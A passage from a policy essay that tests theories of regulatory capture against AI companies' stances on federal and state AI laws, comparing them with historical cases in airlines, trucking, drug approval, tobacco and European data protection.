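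The companies' own proposals are a weak test of the theory. Microsoft's 2023 plan to license data centres fits it fairly well, because the plan would have favoured companies that could spread the cost over many customers, but it did not limit the number of licences. Google's plan would put industry representatives on the board of the body that writes the standards, which would give existing developers a chance to choose rules they already meet. None of the plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in June 2026 relies on a tax on computing power or an auction of permits. But like these plans, the main bills in Congress rely on tests and audits, so the companies had little reason to discuss taxes or auctions.

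### Promises that head off a law

A company can sometimes avoid a strict law by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this in three stages. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to fund a campaign for stricter rules. If they do, both groups lobby the government, which sets the rules. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

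A simplified example shows how much firms have to offer. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign to win it would cost $40 million. The campaigners would come out $60 million ahead, so voluntary measures worth slightly more than that would persuade them not to campaign. If the campaign cost only $5 million, the firms would have to offer more than $95 million, almost as much as the law is worth, and might prefer to risk the law being passed. If it cost more than $100 million, they wouldn't have to offer anything.

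So voluntary measures should appear when a law is a real threat but still expensive to win. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on 17 toxic chemicals whose release the government did not regulate. US emissions of these chemicals fell by 40 percent from 1987 to 1992, and emissions were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups. They allowed for the possibility that pollution led people to join. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, but it may also reflect other pressures, such as customers who prefer cleaner companies.

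Heading off a law in this way doesn't necessarily hurt the public. In the model, when firms succeed, both they and consumers can end up better off than after a political fight, because consumers get cleaner production without paying for a campaign. But the model assumes that firms can't go back on their voluntary measures. That assumption is hard to apply to AI, because an AI company can usually rewrite its own safety policy.

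*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested experimentally how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict rules, especially when every company in the industry took part.

The executive order of June 2, 2026 looks like an attempt at the same bargain. In late May, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the White House was renegotiating a draft that included a 90-day government review of new models. One option was to drop early disclosure altogether. The final order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and stated that it created no licensing requirement, though Congress could still create one.

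If companies wanted the order to head off a law, we would expect them to cooperate with the review and tell Congress that nothing more was necessary. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government while officials developed the approach behind the order. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI argued that voluntary review was enough. Anthropic asked that month for a legal power to block models, and on the day of the order OpenAI published a proposal for federal testing that would eventually be compulsory.

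Cooperation also failed to protect Anthropic from coercion. The company had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The Commerce Department restricted the model anyway, ten days after the president's order set up a voluntary system.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, fits the theory better. On December 3, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Most leading developers are taking part, although the experiments found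 the strongest effect when every company in an industry joined. The deadlines fall while Congress is considering three frontier bills, so legislators who oppose those bills can say audits are already under way.

The signatories may have had different reasons, though. OpenAI had endorsed compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act earlier in September, so it was not signing the accord to avoid that law. Meta is more likely to have had that motive. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay did not mention outside audits, but Meta then agreed to hire an auditor. The theory would gain support if Meta now cited the accord as a reason to reject mandatory audits, and lose support if Meta endorsed them.

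### A weak federal law that replaces stronger state laws

Weak regulation can also serve an industry. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Orbach similarly argues in *A State of Inaction* that companies can profit when the government does nothing about a flaw in the market.

For an AI company facing many state laws, the best outcome might be a light federal law that preempts them. It would cost little to comply with, and it would override stronger rules that states had already passed or might pass later. A company that wants this outcome has reason to ask for broad preemption and offer as little as possible in return.

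In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan, proposing that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI that month. Later in 2025, Meta set up a political committee to oppose state AI bills.

Anthropic disagreed. In spring 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times that June and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

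In their 2026 requests, OpenAI and Anthropic offered more in return. OpenAI proposed building on existing state laws before displacing them, and Anthropic insisted on a federal law at least as strong as its own framework.

A request for preemption isn't proof of corrosive capture, because complying with many different state laws is expensive even if none of them is strict. A better test is whether the company would accept the strictest state law as the national rule. A company that wanted weak regulation, rather than just uniformity, would refuse. Anthropic passes this test easily. OpenAI passes it for existing rules, since it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits and which Transformer called the country's strictest AI law to date. But no state requires a licence, so the test can't show how OpenAI would respond if one did.

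A company benefits if it can endorse a bill while its political allies hold back. Transformer reports that the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 315. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of a political committee whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supported the bill only after it had passed. However, a donor's opinions are not necessarily those of his company.

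OpenAI moved from favoring voluntary cooperation in 2025 to favoring stronger federal rules in 2026, but its motives need not have changed. States kept passing laws, and each one made a weak federal deal harder to get. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the Illinois bill, told Transformer that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". In May 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. Transformer judged the offer untenable once Illinois had passed its audit requirement. So a company that cared only about profit would have had to accept a stronger federal law in 2026 than in 2025 to get the same preemption.

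### Which theory fits which company?

| Company | Theory that fits best | What the theory leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Corrosive capture in 2025, fear of official discretion in 2026 | Its 2023 request for a licensing agency |
| Anthropic | Fear of official discretion | Its request for a power to block its own models |
| Google | Preference for rules that industry helps to write | Hassabis's suggestion that tests could become compulsory |
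| Meta | Corrosive capture or promises that head off a law | Little |
| Microsoft | Preference for rules that create rents, in 2023 | Smith's appeal for light regulation in 2025 |
| xAI | None | Musk's support for SB 1047 |

These theories fit Meta's record best, but Meta's opposition is also the easiest to explain without them, because its open-weight models already gave it a strong reason to oppose licensing. Fear of official discretion explains why Anthropic wants limits on a blocking power, but not why it wants officials to have that power at all.

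Several of the theories predict the same behaviour. A company that fears rent extraction and one that wants weak regulation will both oppose giving officials a veto, so OpenAI's rejection of one in June 2026 fits either motive, as well as a wish to avoid delay. A strict licence with published criteria, a firm deadline and a quick appeal to a court would help to distinguish these motives, because a company that feared extraction could accept it, while one that wanted weak rules would still object.

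Voluntary audits are just as ambiguous. A company might hire an auditor under the White House Accord to head off a law, to strengthen its case for replacing state laws with a light federal one, to prepare for a law it expects to pass, or because it believes audits are useful. Only the first two motives would lead it to resist a bill that made the same audits compulsory.

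## How have established firms in other industries treated licensing and approval rules?

In older industries, we can compare what established firms said about a rule with how it later affected competition. Firms have often defended existing entry barriers, and the results suggest those barriers did benefit them. But they have also fought new rules that later helped them.

### Truckers and airlines defended the barriers they had

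Until the late 1970s, American airlines and most interstate trucking companies needed a federal certificate for the routes they served. Stigler cited both industries as examples of controlled entry. From 1950 to 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a scheduled airline, and it granted none.

When Congress considered opening the airline market to competition, most large airlines opposed the change, but United, the largest, supported it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had tended to award new routes to weaker carriers, so regulation held United back even though it protected the industry as a whole. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and new low-cost competitors soon appeared. Two established airlines went bankrupt, Braniff in 1982 and Continental in 1983, although a recession and expensive fuel also hurt them.

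Trucking companies and the Teamsters, their drivers' union, blocked reform in 1971 and fought it again before Congress opened the market in 1980. By 1990 there were more than 40,000 licensed carriers, over twice as many as in 1980, according to Thomas Gale Moore's *Trucking Deregulation*. Peltzman writes in ProMarket that freight prices fell and the railroads recovered. The union had good reason to resist, because unionised drivers earned about 50 percent more than other drivers under regulation but less than 30 percent more afterwards, according to Nancy Rose's *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (1987).

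These companies had worked under entry controls for about four decades, so they knew what they would lose if the controls ended, while a company facing a new rule has to guess how it will be affected.

### Drug makers fought a rule that may have helped the largest of them

The American drug industry defended its patents while resisting another barrier to competitors, a requirement to prove that new drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug prices in December 1959 and wanted to lower them, partly by weakening the patents that keep out copies of existing drugs. His bill also came to require companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was effective. Since 1938 they had only had to show that it was safe.

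The drug industry objected to the proof requirement as well as to the attack on patents. The Cry Wolf Project, which collects business warnings about proposed regulations, quotes 1962 testimony by Theodore Klumpp, a drug company president and former FDA medical director, who compared letting a central authority settle medical disagreements to "a totalitarian system". The project also quotes Eugene Beesley, chairman of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, who warned that needless delays to lifesaving drugs could cause disease and death.

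Congress passed the law in October 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of European babies. By then, according to *Orphans in the Market*, Congress had removed most of the measures meant to increase price competition. The National Library of Medicine's introduction to an interview with the FDA official Winton Rankin (1974) says Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide. The drug companies kept their patents but had to accept the approval rule they had opposed.

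That rule required companies to get FDA clearance before testing a drug on people, and a drug no longer reached the market automatically if the agency missed its deadline. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would give AI developers the kind of automatic release that drug makers lost. Drugs already on sale also had to meet the new standard, so established firms could lose existing products. *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (Russell, 1972) concerns an appeal by a manufacturer whose drug Lutrexin had lost its approval for lack of evidence that it worked.

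Some of the drug industry's warnings about delay and paperwork came true. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for another in 1968. Admittedly crude data in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, show that average approval times rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Individual officials could also have great power. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, and FDA staff members told Seidman this was because of a single reviewer who distrusted drug companies and thought the market already had enough drugs.

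The drug companies were less hostile to safety arguments that applied to smaller competitors. During the 1960s, reformers wanted doctors to prescribe cheap generic versions of brand-name drugs. Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform* describes how large manufacturers and many doctors replied that this was dangerous, partly because generics usually came from small firms whose reputation nobody could guarantee.

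### How much did the 1962 law reduce competition?

Peltzman published the best-known estimate in 1973. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to model the number of new drugs as a response to growing demand, then forecast how many would have appeared later without the law. The forecast was 41 a year, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a page critical of the agency. Companies had introduced an average of 40 a year before the law and only 16 a year after it. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

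He also estimated that this saved patients about $100 million a year because they bought fewer ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them. They lost roughly another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition and cost more. The $50 million is an estimate of the kind of gain Stigler's theory says established firms seek.

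Grabowski and his co-authors criticize Peltzman's forecast because his model left out everything besides the law that might have made drugs harder to develop. Scientists may have already made the easier discoveries, thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious, and better safety tests may have raised costs even without the law. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before 1962, and a 1968 dissertation by Beckman found no observable effect of the law on that decline between 1963 and 1967.

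The FDA argued that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant ones. But its own lists of important drugs kept changing. A table in Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* shows that four official assessments from the early 1970s counted 21, eight, nine and four important drugs among those introduced in 1959. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined. He argued that his analysis depended as much on drugs the law had kept companies from developing as on drugs sold abroad but not in the United States.

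A comparison with Britain addresses some of these objections. Britain did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971, but its companies faced the same scientific limits and alarm about thalidomide. Grabowski and his co-authors therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry produced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell to about a third in Britain and about a sixth in the United States. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States anyway, American regulation roughly halved the number of new drugs per research dollar.

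Their full estimates imply that the law multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. This accounts for more than a third of the total rise in cost, so Peltzman was probably right that the law mattered but wrong to treat it as the only cause. One weakness of the comparison is that the British data include only two years from before the law.

Fewer new drugs also meant that older ones kept more of the market:

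| Period | New drugs introduced in the US | Their share of prescription drug sales at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | 5.5% |

This doesn't settle whether established companies gained, because they also developed many of the new drugs. Grabowski cites several studies that found a sharp fall in the return on drug research after 1962. A large company could earn more from its old products and less from its new ones.

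Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated the net effect of FDA rules on firms of different sizes, with size measured by research spending. He again used British trends to separate the rules' effect from other changes. Small American firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained overall because weaker competition raised their sales by more than enough to offset the loss.

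If Thomas is right, the largest drug companies gained from a kind of regulation that their trade association had fought, so their opposition in 1962 was not evidence that the rule would fail to protect them. But the finding covers only the largest firms. A medium-sized company with several successful drugs was also an incumbent and may have been right to expect a loss.

Later evidence on generic drugs also suggests that approval rules protect existing sellers. *Peltzman Revisited*, by Casey Mulligan, examines what changed after a 2017 law made it easier to get approval to manufacture generics. Significantly more companies entered the market, and consumer prices fell.

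### How an honest regulator can favour established firms

Stigler would have taken the large firms' gains as a sign that they had captured the FDA. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) gives the mathematical model for his reply that even an honest regulator may favour such firms.

The regulator in the model cares about its reputation for keeping people safe. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, and recalling the drug later doesn't repair it. But patients want new treatments, so the regulator can't delay forever. It updates its estimate of how dangerous the drug is as trial results arrive, and approves the drug once the estimate is low enough. The less certain the regulator is, the more it can gain by waiting for further results, and the lower the estimate must fall before it approves.

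Its uncertainty after t years of trials is

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1/S₀ + t/σ²)

σ² is the amount of random noise in the trials, and S₀ is the regulator's uncertainty at the start, which is its uncertainty about the drug plus its uncertainty about the company. The regulator learns something about how careful a company is from every product the company submits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ² is 1 and that the regulator's uncertainty is 1 about the drug and 1 about a new company, so S₀ is 2. For a company with a long record, uncertainty about the company has fallen to 0.1, so S₀ is 1.1. The regulator needs 18 months of trials to reduce its uncertainty to 0.5 for the new company's drug, but only about 13 for the established company's. In the full model, the regulator does not wait for one fixed level of certainty, but familiarity speeds up approval in the same way.

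Carpenter shows that a familiar company whose products are somewhat more dangerous than average may still get approval sooner than an unknown one, because the regulator knows what to expect from it.

Drug approval also favors the first companies to treat a disease, because patients with no treatment put the most pressure on the regulator. The first drug for a disease tends to be approved quickly, while later drugs wait longer, even if they are known to work better. Large companies benefit from this if they usually enter new markets first. They can also survive a delay that would leave a start-up without money or investors.

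Real approval times fit the model. Carpenter cites a 1997 study by Mary Olson of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, which found that the FDA approved drugs faster when they came from companies with more employees, more research spending and more previous applications. But capture could produce the same pattern. Rankin, the FDA official, recalled that industry representatives had spent too much time "running up and down the halls" of the bureau that reviewed drugs. Carpenter argues that approval times alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

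An AI licensing agency would probably start with the same kind of bias. Federal testers already know Anthropic's models and staff, for example, and would know much less about a new company. Anthropic might therefore get its licences sooner even if nobody at the agency wanted to help it. The advantage would be weaker if models changed so much between generations that the agency could learn little from a company's record.

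### Opponents that changed sides

Large firms sometimes stop fighting a rule once they have paid to comply with it. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration set limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. Manufacturers took their challenge to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981. By 1992, the large firms no longer wanted the rule changed, according to the economist Kip Viscusi, whom Carpenter quotes. They had already bought the necessary equipment, and any newcomer would have to buy it too.

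Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, first fought FDA regulation of cigarettes, then came to support it before it became law. When the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, Philip Morris joined its rivals in suing the agency, and the Supreme Court ruled for the companies in 2000. Philip Morris then began to support a law that would give the FDA this authority. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, which Congress passed in 2009.

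Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States when the Tobacco Control Act passed in 2009. The law let companies keep selling products that had been on the market in February 2007, but generally required FDA authorisation for new ones. It also restricted advertising, which smaller brands needed to win customers from Marlboro. Critics called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

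Philip Morris may also have had reasons besides protection from rivals for seeking regulation. In *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco*, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone (2005) found from the company's internal documents that it hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. A poor public image had been hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale.

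Philip Morris still sold about half of American cigarettes several years after the law passed. This is consistent with the law having protected the company, but it had sold about half before the law too, and no comparable country or market shows what would have happened without the law.

The law also left a gap, because the FDA did not extend its rules to e-cigarettes until 2016. A start-up called Juul came to dominate that market, and in 2018 Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul. A leading company with a favourable rule can still lose customers to a substitute that the rule doesn't yet cover.

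### Large technology companies and European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a recent case in which large technology companies resisted a rule and economists then measured its effect on competition. It is not a licence, since companies don't need permission before they handle personal data.

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012. American technology companies and their trade associations lobbied heavily to weaken it, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. In 2013, the website LobbyPlag showed that some members had copied passages word for word from documents by Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. The final regulation took effect in May 2018. Less than a year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the Washington Post that more countries should adopt rules like it.

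In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained market share.

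Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer among advertising suppliers. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Christian Peukert and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and also found that Google gained share. Google gained because it lost less business than its competitors, so it did not necessarily earn more. For example, if a company's share rises from 40 to 45 percent while the market shrinks by 15 percent, its sales still fall by more than 4 percent.

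The effect on new products was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many of those apps would never have competed seriously with a large company, but a few might have.

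The large companies may have misjudged the GDPR when they lobbied against it, but they may also have been right, because a company can gain market share from a rule and still be worse off. The GDPR lets regulators fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion.

### What do broader studies show?

Economists chose most of these cases because they were important or surprising, so they are no basis for calculating how often rules protect the firms that oppose them. Cases in which incumbents fought a rule that only cost them money attract less attention, and there may be many besides Sunstein's example of compulsory rear-view cameras.

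Studies of the whole economy avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, 2023) estimated the share of each company's wage bill that goes to employees who work on compliance. The share averaged between 1.3 and 3.3 percent, and it rose with company size up to about 500 employees and then fell. On this measure, regulation gives the largest companies an advantage over medium-sized ones, their most likely challengers, while very small companies often escape it.

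In *The Failure of Free Entry*, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon (2019) concluded that new American firms had become less likely to enter profitable industries largely because of regulation and lobbying, and that regulation hurt small firms most in industries that lobbied heavily. However, in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok (2018) compared industries and found little or no link between the amount of federal regulation and the fall in new businesses. Both studies combine many kinds of rules, and a licence could have a much stronger effect than the average rule.

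For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues randomly selected 98 issues on which Washington lobbyists were working and followed each for several years. Policy did not change on about 60 percent of them. Groups that defended existing policy had a large advantage, while having more money than the other side helped surprisingly little.

This may be why companies often resist new rules and defend old ones. Peltzman's examples of resistance include the consumer laws of the early 1900s, the labour laws of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s. The United States has no AI licensing law, so an AI company that opposes one today is in the same position as the drug makers in 1962, who faced new rules, rather than the truckers in 1980, who were defending old ones. After holding a licence for a few years, the same company might lobby to keep the licensing requirement.

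## Are AI companies' calls for safety rules an attempt at regulatory capture?

Since 2023, investors, researchers and a White House official have alleged that AI companies asking for safety rules exaggerate AI's dangers so that the government will shut out their competitors. Companies that fight a new rule, as drug makers did in 1962, avoid the suspicion that they wrote it for their own benefit.

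### The charge in 2023 and 2024

Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's term "bootleggers and Baptists" to supporters of AI regulation in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if the government protected a cartel of approved vendors from start-ups and open-source developers. He thought the bootleggers usually win in such coalitions because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

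That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models. Meta's Yann LeCun then accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that governments should start discussing the risks well before dangerous systems existed.

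Hinton's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies invented the fear, but not to Andreessen, whose theory assumes that the Baptists are sincere and that companies exploit their warnings.

The accusers had interests too. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of some capture accusations, including Andreessen's and LeCun's. Andreessen's firm funded start-ups, and LeCun's employer was giving its models away. But these interests don't disprove the accusations, just as the AI companies' interests don't disprove their warnings.

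Yandle applied his theory to AI in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, a 2024 essay in Reason. It casts Altman as a Baptist because he appeals to the survival of humanity, and as a potential bootlegger because he could help set standards for everyone else. Yandle allows that the appeal may be altruistic, and he worries more about constant cooperation between companies and officials. In a regulatory "sandbox", where developers try out products under official supervision, companies could learn what their competitors are building and lose the incentive to outdo them.

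Yandle also counts Microsoft and Google among the potential bootleggers who answered Altman's call. Microsoft did ask for licences, but Google had told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred existing regulators to a new AI agency, so it was not asking for the protection Yandle describes.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that intense competition may lead AI companies to seek protection from the state. The lead in AI has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Companies also know far more about their models than officials do, so they can influence the legal definitions that determine who has to comply. R Street considers many safety advocates sincere, but argues that their alliance with self-interested companies can raise rivals'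 costs as effectively as direct lobbying.

This argument establishes a motive and an opportunity for capture. R Street does not identify an AI law that has raised a rival's costs, and it mentions another possible motive, heading off harsher regulation. A company with that motive would want weaker rules. Metcalf's 2025 article in AI & Society also warns that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture. Such warnings are a good reason to read a bill closely, but they don't show that capture has happened.

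### Sacks against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was responding to a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fears of advanced AI. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

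Clark replied that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company wanted a federal standard. A week later, Amodei cited the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from the strictest requirements. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The point about customers is only partly convincing. Most start-ups that buy access to Claude build products on it and will never train a frontier model. Anthropic could want those customers to thrive and still want to hold back the few start-ups that might compete with it. The revenue threshold is better evidence against regulatory capture, because it helps potential competitors too.

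The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. If true, the remark would be striking evidence of intent, but Baker heard it second-hand, and an Anthropic executive called it nonsense. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange that followed.

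Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Replying to Baker on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Sacks then warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay.

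Sacks's two complaints are in tension, because a review queue that delayed every American model would delay Anthropic's too. Anthropic could still profit if officials reviewed its models faster than its rivals', or if the rules removed free models that compete with Claude.

Amodei's reply is weakest on those free models. A revenue threshold protects start-ups but not a large company that publishes open-weight models, as Meta has done. Officials can't recall a published model, so they would have to stop a dangerous one before release. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Until he says what those rules would be, critics can't judge whether he would protect those competitors.

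### What would count as proof?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter argues that anyone who alleges capture should provide three things:

1. **A public-interest benchmark.** This is a reasoned account of which policy would serve the public, and critics must be able to challenge it.
2. **A shift.** Policy has to have moved away from the benchmark and towards what the industry wants.
3. **A cause.** The industry must have deliberately sought the shift, and its actions must plausibly explain a substantial part of it.

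Wei and colleagues adapt this into a shorter definition, in which capture is a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under either definition, lobbying is not capture if it fails or if it produces a rule that is good for the public.

Congress never adopted Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, so it was not regulatory capture. It could have been an attempt at capture, but to prove that, a critic would need evidence that OpenAI wanted licensing in order to exclude rivals.

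SB 53 is a better test because California enacted it. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced amendments that drew on the "trust, but verify" approach of a working group of AI experts that Governor Newsom had convened (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The group's recommendations can serve as a benchmark, though other experts might have made different ones.

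Legislators then dropped mandatory audits, cut the maximum penalty and raised the revenue threshold. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Amodei's account supports that explanation. In December 2026 he defended Anthropic's record in a long post on X, translated in full into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He writes that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would not oppose it. Amodei has an interest in this account because it explains why Anthropic endorsed a weaker law than it had wanted. But his account agrees with Winshell's reporting on the main point.

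SB 53 therefore comes closer to meeting Carpenter's criteria than Altman's proposal does, but the changes weakened the law and exempted more small companies from its strictest duties. That would be corrosive capture, the opposite of what Sacks alleged. The benchmark is also open to doubt, because a legislature could follow "trust, but verify" without compulsory audits, for instance by protecting whistleblowers, as SB 53 does.

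Sacks was right that Anthropic had helped to spread state regulation. In the post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei claims a key role in passing Illinois's law, which he considers the strongest in the country. He also says SB 53 allowed Anthropic to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. But Sacks would still have to show that these laws benefit AI companies at the public's expense.

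### What have researchers found?

In most of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024, experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it mattered. One said that developers weren't trying to protect commercial success because their products hadn't achieved it yet. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run could cost billions of dollars.

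Developers now have much more to protect. By August 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although the country had little such policy in early 2024. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation, so they might have struggled to agree on a benchmark for judging capture. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews show what informed outsiders feared, which may differ from what companies were doing.

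A former congressional staffer in the study described how a large company can subtly raise its rivals' costs by asking for a law that requires what it already does. The company avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's argument that SB 53 would hold other developers to practices Anthropic already followed fits this description, but it is also consistent with an honest worry that competition makes companies careless.

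Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies sound more supportive of AI regulation in public than in private. If so, confidential documents may be better evidence of a company's views on regulation than its speeches.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in news articles. They identified 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and hiring former officials to exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of the articles, and that it is red tape, in 15 percent. Both are arguments for less regulation, so they also point towards corrosive capture.

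The count doesn't measure how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure that. They drew 75 of the articles from Reuters and the other 25 from a collection that researchers had put together on regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in that collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the choice of articles strongly affects the result.

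Two people read each article and separately listed the mechanisms they saw. Their lists matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They then settled most disagreements by discussion and dropped the instances they could not agree on.

Some of the mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter's criteria. For example, Birhane and colleagues include cases where companies disregard or misinterpret existing copyright and privacy laws. Breaking a law may harm the public, but it doesn't change the policy.

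### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page text never mentions Anthropic. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices.

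The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. The Commerce Department would oversee them, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

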